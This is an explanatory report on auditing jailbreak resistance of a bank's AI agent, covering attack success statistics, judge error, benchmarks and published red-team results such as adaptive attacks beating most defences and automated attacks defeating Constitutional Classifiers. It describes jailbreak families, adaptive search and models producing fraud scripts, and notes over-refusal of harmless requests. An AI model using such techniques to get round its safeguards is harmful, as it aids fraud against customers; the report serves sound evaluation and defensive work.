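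The requests may also be too similar to count separately. Twenty versions of the same scene from a play might provide little more information than one. Kaur applies a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones. If the prompts in each group always succeeded or failed together, 300 would provide only as much as 30.

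Drawing prompts at random would still not reproduce what an attacker does. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. For example, 300 refusals in English would not rule out a weakness in Portuguese. A fraudster who found that weakness would write in Portuguese every time and could keep trying after each refusal.

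A good demonstration can be a poor guide even to ordinary use. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models, each in three configurations, on six financial document tasks. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed a "demonstration bar" of one correct run on one case. Only 32 also passed a "production bar", which required at least 99 per cent accuracy across all cases and repeats and set other criteria such as consistent output. One model could appear able to spot when an account statement didn't add up, but its yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time, and it did much worse at finding the missing amount.

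Ahuja set both thresholds by personal judgement, and none of the tasks involved jailbreaks. Some inputs were deliberately tricky, such as names that nearly matched those on a reference list, but every model got the same inputs. An attacker would adapt to the particular safeguard, so the gap could well be wider for jailbreaks.

### What a demonstration does show

The half hour with the product manager was still useful. It showed the auditor that the build on her screen had a working safeguard, which was connected to the agent and handled plain requests for help with fraud. The auditor also saw the agent's refusal message and could judge whether an honest customer would understand it.

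A demonstration is also a cheap way to find serious faults. If the agent writes the fraud script when asked directly, the bank can fix that before paying skilled people to attack the agent. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide for security testers, recommends checking that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, a tester cannot tell whether a filter failed under attack or was never switched on.

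The auditor can also interrupt a live session, for example to ask the product manager to turn off the filter on a test copy of the agent and repeat a request. If the agent still refuses, the model's own training is probably responsible, and the demonstration may have shown nothing about the filter.

### When a demonstration is staged

Chief Justice Warren (1965), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, explained how American law treats a demonstration that is not what it seems. Colgate-Palmolive advertised its shaving cream, Rapid Shave, in three television commercials. The announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturising power, then someone applied it to what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved the surface clean. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. The company had a practical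 reason for using a prop, because real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on television.

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the company no longer disputed that it had misrepresented the soaking time. It argued that the hidden prop didn't matter if the cream could do what the commercial showed. The Court accepted that the commercials made three representations: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that viewers were seeing the experiment. It assumed the first two were true and still found the commercials deceptive, because the third was false and left viewers relying on the company's word when they had been offered proof.

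Under the Court's reasoning, advertisers may film actors enjoying "ice cream" that is really mashed potato, as long as they don't invite viewers to judge its texture for themselves. Similarly, the vendor of the bank's filter could probably put a mocked-up warning screen in a brochure. But if the vendor made a video inviting customers to watch the filter stop an attack, and didn't disclose that an engineer had scripted the refusal, the video would probably be deceptive. The vendor could not defend it by showing that the real filter would have blocked the same message.

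The ruling is less useful against selective demonstrations. A vendor that films its real filter blocking 20 hand-picked requests has not used a prop, though the FTC would still expect it to have a reasonable basis for any performance claim in the video.

Editing can also mislead. In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model appeared to recognise and respond to drawings and gestures. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, a notice at the start disclosed that Google had shortened some sequences, but viewers had to click "more" below the video to learn that Google had also reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, asked whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance and speed. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists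 Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to unlist the standalone video and that the watchdog did not rule on the merits.

Shortened answers would be a bigger problem in a demonstration of safeguards. An agent might open with a refusal but supply the fraud script two paragraphs later, and an editor could cut the video after the refusal.

### How to make a demonstration stronger

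The auditor can get better evidence by taking over most of the product manager's choices. The most useful step is to bring requests that the bank has not seen and so cannot have rehearsed. If the auditor draws them at random from a larger set, the zero-failure bound also applies, at least to requests like those in the set. The next session will need new requests, because the bank will have seen the old ones.

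The demonstration should use the same agent that serves customers. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to match the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration used in production, and to send attacks through the whole system so that the test includes its filters. The simplest way to do this is for the auditor to log in with an ordinary customer account on their own laptop.

Each request needs several runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that three runs per prompt at temperature zero made models look uniformly safe, and warns that such shallow tests do not assess reliability under sustained use. The right number of runs depends partly on the temperature. For one of Larsen's models, a single run at temperature zero matched the verdict from repeated runs almost 99 per cent of the time. At temperature 1.0, one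 run matched it 90 per cent of the time and three runs matched it about 95 per cent of the time.

The auditor should keep a recording of the demonstration that includes every request, full reply, tool call, setting and time, even for attempts the presenter abandoned. Someone who was not in the room can then score the replies and rerun the requests that produced doubtful ones.

Harmless requests belong in the session too, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, Command R 7B made unsafe tool calls on the smallest share of harmful requests, 11 per cent. But it rarely used its tools, even for harmless requests, where it called one only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. For the bank, the best harmless requests are close to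 the forbidden subject, such as a question from a woman who fears that a caller has tricked her father into revealing his passcode.

A stronger session might use 30 disguised fraud requests, drawn at random from a large set, and 30 harmless ones, with five runs of each. If the agent refuses the fraud requests in all 150 runs, the auditor should calculate the 95 per cent upper confidence bound from the 30 requests, because five runs of the same request are not independent. Up to about 9.5 per cent of the requests in the set (1 − 0.05^(1/30)) might still succeed at least once in five tries. If the agent also refused 24 of the 30 harmless requests, much of its clean record would come from refusing most requests, including those from honest customers.

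## How an adversarial test measures jailbreak resistance

In an adversarial test, people or programs attack a product and count how often they succeed. The count depends heavily on the setup, so two teams could test the same agent in the same week and report success rates of 1 per cent and 63 per cent without either making a mistake.

### The claim and the attacker

The bank's control is too absolute to test, so the bank and its auditor might agree on a narrower claim: version 4 of the agent on the Irish website gives a usable fraud script for fewer than 5 per cent of disguised requests when a member of the public tries each request up to ten times. A good result would support only that claim and show nothing about the Portuguese website.

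The claim contains a short threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can put in. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, covers attackers' goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, which make a useful checklist. The bank's attacker wants a script to read out over the phone. He has an ordinary customer account and cannot see the filter's scores. A dishonest employee who could see them would be much more dangerous, because he could reword a message until it scored just under the threshold.

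The threat model also determines which safeguards the test should include. A real fraudster might lose his account after a few refused requests. If the bank exempts the testers' accounts from closure, it removes that safeguard from the test. The exemption is reasonable if fraudsters can easily open new accounts, but the report should mention it.

### Requests and disguises

The testers need requests that the bank's policy clearly prohibits. They should send each request in plain words before disguising it, because if the agent answers the plain version, an answer to the disguised version doesn't show that the disguise made a difference.

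They then disguise the requests. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Maple, Tapwal and others at the industry consortium MLCommons sort single-message jailbreaks into four families by how each manipulates the model. Suppose the bank's testers use 50 requests from each family and try each request ten times.

| Family | How it works, in general terms | Requests that succeeded at least once |
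|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters the wording or spelling and keeps the meaning | 0 of 50 |
| Encoding abuse | Writes the request in an unusual format or character set | 1 of 50 |
| Overt carriers | Wraps the request in an open pretext, such as role play | 1 of 50 |
| Composition and ordering | Builds the request from fragments within one message | 6 of 50 |

Eight of the 200 requests (4 per cent) succeeded. But the rate for composition was 12 per cent, and a fraudster who discovered this would use only composition. The overall rate also depends on how many requests come from each family. If the testers had used 150 perturbations and divided the other 50 requests equally among the remaining families, the same agent's overall rate would have been about 1.3 per cent. A report should therefore give the result for each family.

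The taxonomy leaves out attacks in other languages and attacks that unfold over several messages, in which a fraudster may build up to his request gradually. The bank would have to add both.

### Success per attempt and per request

"Attack success rate" can mean the rate per attempt or the rate per request. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per request is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds within the attempt budget, which is the number of attempts the tester allows per request. The bank's testers made 2,000 attempts and 20 succeeded, so the rate per attempt was 1 per cent. Those 20 successes came from eight requests, which made the rate per request 4 per cent.

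The success rate per request can be much higher than the rate per attempt when testers make many attempts at each request. If every attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If instead 1 per cent of requests always succeed and the others never do, the rate per request is still 1 per cent after 100 attempts. An auditor who sees only the rate per attempt, which is 1 per cent in both cases, cannot tell which case applies.

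They also call for different remedies. In the first case, anybody patient enough will get a script, so the bank should limit attempts by closing suspicious accounts. In the second, limiting attempts doesn't help, and engineers should look for what the successful requests have in common.

Most real systems probably fall in between. The simplest way to find out where a system falls is to report the rate per request after one, ten and 100 attempts. Testers should also define an attempt, because sending the same words again is a weaker attack than rewording them after each refusal. They should set the number of attempts beforehand, or they could stop whenever the result looked good.

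### Mistakes by the judge

Somebody has to decide which answers count as successful jailbreaks. With 2,000 answers to score, the bank's testers use a language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose its sensitivity is 90 per cent and its specificity 98 per cent, and it flags 60 answers, or 3 per cent. The testers can estimate the true rate with a standard correction:

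true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1 per cent

About 23 of the 2,000 attempts actually succeeded. The judge flagged about 20 of these, but also wrongly flagged about 40 failed attempts, so two-thirds of the flagged answers were false alarms. This happened even though the judge classified about 98 per cent of failed attempts correctly, because failed attempts were so much more common than successful ones.

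False alarms inflate the rate per request even more. A request that fails all ten times has ten chances to trigger a false alarm, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The judge would wrongly mark about 35 of the 192 resisted requests as successes, and the bank would report a rate per request of about 22 per cent instead of 4.

The correction works only if the testers know the judge's error rates precisely. If the specificity were 97 per cent instead of 98, the corrected rate would be zero. The testers could estimate specificity by having people label 200 failed attacks, but the estimate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to just over 3 per cent.

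Having people read all 60 flagged answers is cheaper and more reliable for the bank. They would confirm about 20 and discard the rest. Dividing 20 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives about 22, which includes the roughly two successes the judge missed.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It is best-practice guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU. For jailbreaks, a representative sample should include answers to every family of attack, because an automated judge that scores ordinary prose accurately may not recognise a fraud script in an unusual format.

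### How much independent evidence a test contains

The bank's rate of 4 per cent is below the agreed limit of 5, but the claim concerns all requests of this kind, and the testers tried only 200. The 95 per cent confidence interval for eight successes in 200 runs from about 2 to 8 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate well above the limit. At the same observed rate, the testers would need around 2,000 requests to bring the top of the interval below 5 per cent. (If no request had succeeded, they would use the zero-failure bound instead.)

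Even this interval is too narrow if the testers wrote a few templates, such as a scene from a play, and inserted different requests into each. Suppose they made 100 prompts from each of ten templates, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Another 1,000 prompts from the same templates would add almost no information, because the full 2,000 would still be equivalent to about 20 independent prompts. Spreading the original 1,000 over 20 templates would nearly double that number, to about 39. If a vendor reports running 50,000 tests, a buyer should ask how many templates the tests used.

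Statistical models can estimate these effects from the test data. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how one type of statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each test item and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. They applied it to the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. None of the three benchmarks measures jailbreak resistance, but the bank could use the same type of statistical model to estimate how much its results vary between templates, requests and repeated attempts.

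### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

The 200 requests are a fixed test set, since the testers wrote them before the test and did not change them in response to the agent's answers. Fixed sets take little work to rerun, so the bank can use this one after every update to check whether the agent has become worse. They are also useful for comparing products.

The main weakness of a fixed set of test requests is that engineers who have seen it can block those exact messages before the next test. A model's developer may also have trained it on a public test set, deliberately or by accident. Keeping some of the requests private helps with both problems.

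In an adaptive attack, the testers adjust their approach to the safeguard they are testing. Suppose the bank's testers finish the fixed set and spend two more days on composition, the most successful family of attacks. They study which versions came closest, rewrite them and try again. On the second afternoon they find one technique that works for 150 of the 200 requests. The original result of 4 per cent is still accurate for the fixed set, but it greatly understates what a determined fraudster could achieve.

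Adaptive attacks are harder to repeat and compare, because the result depends on who carries them out. If one team breaks the bank's agent and another fails to break a competitor's, the first team may have been more skilled. A sensible programme uses both methods and adds each successful adaptive attack to the fixed set, so the bank can check whether its repairs last.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

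The most informative result of an adaptive test may be how much work the attackers needed. Testers can measure this by counting the expert hours spent before someone finds a universal jailbreak. They have to define "universal jailbreak" beforehand, for example as a technique that works on at least eight of ten requests the attacker has not seen.

If nobody succeeds, the test gives a lower limit on the average expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose 20 experts each spend 40 hours attacking the bank's agent and find none. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, those 800 hours show with 95 per cent confidence that finding one takes at least about 267 hours on average. This is the rule of three, with hours in place of requests. Assuming a constant chance favours the bank, because experts probably become more productive as they learn.

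An attacker's effort can also be measured in money. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks the safeguards of leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

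The effort needed to find a jailbreak is often easier to interpret than a success rate. A jailbreak that costs €50,000 to find would deter somebody who hopes to steal €2,000 from one pensioner, but not a gang that plans to use it on thousands of people. Once somebody publishes the technique, everyone else can use it for almost nothing.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Like a demonstration, a test needs harmless requests, and testers should disguise some of these in the same ways as the harmful ones. If the agent refuses to write a fraud script as dialogue for a play, it may have recognised the fraud, or it may refuse anything that involves a play. Asking it for a harmless scene between two bank clerks would help to show which explanation is right.

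Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests matters because such requests are so common. If the bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and refuses 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it turns away about 2,000 honest customers. The bank might accept that for a large improvement in safety, but it cannot decide sensibly without knowing both how often the agent refuses harmless requests and how often jailbreaks succeed.

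A confusing attack prompt can also make an agent look safer than it is. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) notes that some attack prompts may confuse a system into giving harmless answers. An agent that responds with nonsense to a disguised request for a fraud script has not produced the script, but a more capable version might understand the request and write it.

### The MLCommons benchmark

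*AILuminate Security* introduced version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, a large fixed test, in October 2025. The test starts with 1,200 harmful prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crimes and privacy. A program sends the model each prompt in plain form, then sends versions disguised with each attack technique. One language model judges all the answers. The main result is the "resilience gap", which is the share of acceptable answers to plain prompts minus the share under attack.

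Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models with publicly available weights and reported the results without naming the models. On average, 80 per cent of answers were acceptable without an attack and 60 per cent with one. Thirty-five of the models received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for ordinary safety.

A small gap between the scores on plain prompts and under attack can be a bad sign. Sexual content had the smallest gap, about six points, because the models had already done badly on the plain prompts. It also had the lowest share of acceptable answers under attack, 53 per cent. An auditor should therefore look at the score under attack before the gap.

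Interpreting the grades requires similar care, because all except the highest compare a model with a reference model. A model is "Good" if its share of unacceptable answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's. If the reference model gave unacceptable answers to 20 per cent of prompts, a model that did so for 29 per cent would still be "Good".

The judge is a bigger problem. Goel and colleagues checked it on 921 labelled items disguised with the benchmark's attack techniques. It missed 17.1 per cent of the unacceptable answers and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of the acceptable ones. Each of the four other judges they tried involved a trade-off. One wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of the acceptable answers but missed 84.8 per cent of the unacceptable ones.

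These error rates cannot apply to the plain prompts. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7 per cent of acceptable answers would flag that share even if every answer were acceptable, but this judge flagged only about 20 per cent of the answers to plain prompts. It may have raised more false alarms when the prompts were disguised, in which case part of the 20-point gap reflects the judge's mistakes rather than the models'. Or the 921 items may have been unusually hard to judge. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

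Goel and colleagues call the benchmark a draft and say that its judge is not accurate enough for a full release. They also say that the grades do not measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They found that results depended critically on the choice of techniques. Two techniques had a large effect and one had almost none, but the score weights them equally, so including weak techniques makes every model look more resistant.

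### Why earlier tests were hard to defend

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in early 2026. In February it published the taxonomy of attack families, which it described as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). Maple and colleagues explain that earlier jailbreak tests, including version 0.5, had structural weaknesses that made them hard to defend to auditors.

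Many tests had no stated reason for including some attacks and leaving out others, so an auditor could not tell whether the selection represented the attacks a system might face or just the ones the test designers knew. Most of the attacks tended to be well-known techniques such as role play, with few lesser-known ones. Two organisations could also use the same label for different attacks. When a score improved from one year to the next, the system might have become more robust or the attacks might have become easier.

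The taxonomy assigns each prompt to exactly one category, based on how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the intended harm. An auditor can then count the test's prompts in each category and ask about any missing categories.

The taxonomy makes it easier to describe what a test covered, which an auditor needs to know, but it does not guarantee that the test was realistic. Fraudsters do not use the four families equally often, and their next successful technique may not fit any of them. The bank still has to decide whether the test covered the right techniques.

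Maple and colleagues also decided not to publish new scores, because they had not yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each family of attack. An average accuracy could hide a family that the judge nearly always gets wrong. They withheld the exact attack prompts too, because criminals could use them, and recommended giving qualified auditors controlled access to them. An auditor who received only the summary could not check the quality of the attacks.

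### When two success rates are comparable

Suppose the bank is choosing between two filters. One vendor reports an attack success rate of 2 per cent and the other 15 per cent. If the first vendor allowed one attempt per request and the second allowed 100, the second filter could easily be the better one.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They observe that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the attempt budget, the judge and the configuration of the defence. They avoided comparing figures from papers whose methods differed enough to change what the figures measured. They did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the budget or the judge was unclear. For future tests, they recommend fixing attempt budgets in advance and tying results to exact versions.

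Even when two tests use the same methods, a small difference between their results may be due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review recommends using statistical methods to compare models and analysing their errors.

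Adaptive attacks use different prompts for each system, but they can still be consistent with the rule that methods should match. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be the same for every system, but that prompts may have to vary if the aim is to find out what a system can do at its best. By the same logic, a fair comparison of two filters could give each team of attackers the same time, skills, access and judge, and let them write whatever prompts they like.

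There is still little official guidance on jailbreak tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. These stages also make sense for a jailbreak test, but NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The international network's document builds on the draft and explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

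A jailbreak rate alone does not measure harm, because it doesn't show how much a successful jailbreak helps the attacker. The bank's agent might write a script that any fraudster could find online in five minutes. A bank worried about liability may still want to prevent scripts that give the attacker no extra help. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps by comparing what people can do with it and without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about such studies. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI.

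### What a test report has to contain

Goel and colleagues list seven kinds of record that a company should keep for auditors who use their benchmark. Four concern the test: a list of the benchmark's components and versions, details of the computer system, a log of every prompt and answer with hashes, and the results for each category of harm. The other three show what management did with the results: an updated risk assessment, a record of the safeguards the company chose, and minutes of a management review.

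The log is especially valuable because an auditor can use it to check the scoring. But the list has no item for refusals of harmless requests. A test of a single product also needs a threat model suited to that product. The table gives the minimum an auditor would need, with entries for the bank's test.

| Field | Entry for the bank's test |
|---|---|
| Claim and pass mark | Fewer than 5 per cent of disguised fraud requests succeed within ten attempts |
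| System tested | Version 4, Irish website, with hashes of the filter, its settings and the agent's instructions |
| Date and testers | November 9 to 13; an outside firm that the bank paid |
| Threat model | A member of the public with a customer account who cannot see the filter's scores; account closure switched off |
| Harmful requests | 200, written for this test and not shown to the bank beforehand |
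| Attacks | Four families, 50 requests each, from 40 templates; English only, single messages |
| Attempt budget | Ten per request, reworded after each refusal, fixed in advance |
| Judge | A language model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity; people read every flagged answer |
| Results | 20 of 2,000 attempts and 8 of 200 requests succeeded, with figures for each family |
| Uncertainty | 2 to 8 per cent per request before allowing for shared templates; wider afterwards |
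| Adaptive attacks | Two testers for two days; one technique worked on 150 of 200 requests |
| Harmless requests | 6 of 200 refused, half of them disguised |
| Exclusions | 14 attempts repeated after the website timed out |
| Raw records | Every prompt, answer and score, available to the auditor under controlled access |

The uncertainty row shows that the test was too small to establish that the bank passed, although the results row alone might suggest a narrow pass. The adaptive attacks show that anyone with two days to spare can easily break the agent. The auditor can recalculate most of the figures from the raw records, but cannot recover attempts that the testers never logged.

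## What adversarial tests have found

Running a fixed set of known attacks is the easiest way to test a safeguard, and companies can readily advertise a good score. Several teams have since attacked safeguards that did well on such tests, using more time, more skill or attacks designed for that safeguard. Their results give some idea of how far a company can rely on the easier test.

### Twelve published defences

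Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing them with known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. In most of these, a program tries an input and uses the defence's response to write a better one. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

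Defences often failed far more often against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. One defence, which trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads, failed against 2 per cent of a standard set of fixed attacks and 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Two defences that add protective wording to the prompt had failure rates as low as 1 per cent against fixed attacks and more than 95 per cent against adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71 per cent of the time.

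Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks, although adaptive attacks beat those two 98 and 100 per cent of the time. They also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. When they attacked filters, their program could see the filter's confidence score, which the bank's fraudster cannot. The results therefore show that someone can break these defences, but not how hard it would be for an ordinary criminal. Secrecy gives limited protection, though. One defence that relies on a hidden check failed 76 per cent of the time even when the attack program had no information about the check.

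The team also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the defences, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of them counted. Still, a safeguard that survives an automated adaptive attack may fail against many human attackers.

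Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test set can support that limited claim.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published several rounds of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of safeguards that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can therefore see whether a good result holds up in harder tests. The original design pairs an input filter with an output classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from written rules, the "constitution".

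*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for a prototype. Participants had to find one technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports showed a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

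The bounty also revealed faults outside the classifiers. A programming error let participants read up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error. Many of the most successful reports exploited the scoring, for example with answers that earned points because they were very long.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports that the attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points.

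In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to jailbreak a model by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, so Anthropic could have reported that no one had succeeded if the challenge had ended then. Over the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

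The automated figure of 4.4 per cent did little to predict this, because it measures single attempts and the challenge required one technique that worked on everything. The bounty was a closer match. By the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours is compatible with an average of roughly 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce about two. The single success in public was therefore well within the uncertainty of the bounty result, even before allowing for the differences between the two tests.

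Some of those differences helped the participants. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to learn by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the original design and three replacements. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the original design. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them needed an average of 27 hours.

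The final version checks each answer together with the question, which makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in coded language. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which failed on at least one of the eight questions. The system refused only 0.05 per cent of production traffic and required far less extra computation than the original design.

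This looks like a large improvement, but a single event is weak evidence. At the original design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The evidence for lower cost and fewer refusals is stronger because it comes from a month of real traffic.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version either. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty could also have missed universal jailbreaks in the final version.

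In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, announced that an automated attack had beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack cost about $330 in queries, but took months to develop and used far more attempts than most attackers could make unnoticed. The same method beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 at a cost of about $210, on accounts that were exempt from bans. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. The institute recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, since a safeguard that checks each interaction separately cannot detect a long series of probes.

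### How long experts need

UK AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. They broke one system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, but for a system released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new one. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

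A buyer could easily apply the seven hours to the wrong risk. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute found safeguards on other subjects much easier to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by a UK AISI researcher, puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The bank cares about fraud, so a developer's results on biological weapons should not reassure it much. In some cases a model answered a prohibited request without a jailbreak.

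The bank also cannot judge a model's resistance to attack by how capable it is. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the Agent Security Challenge, a large public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI in 2025. The relationship was weak, with differences in GPQA scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation in safeguards to how much effort developers put into building and testing them.

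### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The first version, in June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. A language model without safety restrictions wrote the attacks, so no human expert took part.

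A program flagged apparent jailbreaks, and five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges classified it as one.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
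| Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Search through many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The fixed disguises rarely worked, though the table slightly exaggerates how much worse they did than search. Franco tried six disguises per request and counted each as an attempt, but counted a whole search as one. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the disguises worked on only about 1 per cent of requests, an eighth of the rate for search.

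Search, the harder test, succeeded 12 times as often as persuasion against Fable 5, nearly three times as often against Opus 4.8, and only slightly more often against Fable 5.1. Because the ratio varied so much, a tester could not have predicted the search result by multiplying the persuasion result by a standard factor. An auditor who saw only the persuasion result for Fable 5 would have thought the model almost immune to jailbreaks.

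Much of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies, which it gave to 44 per cent of the persuasion and search attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. When it did answer, search attempts succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time, close to the 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8. An empty reply still protects the bank, so the lower overall success rate for attacks is a real benefit. But all the requests were harmful, so the results cannot show whether Fable 5 also gives honest customers more empty replies.

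The figures depend heavily on the judges and how many must agree. The combined rate for Opus 4.8 would be 10.4 per cent if one vote out of five were enough, and 1.4 per cent if all five had to agree. Fable 5 did best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when only one or two votes were needed. The June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges, one of which had confirmed nearly every case it reviewed. It put the success rate of the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 at about 11 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent in the revision.

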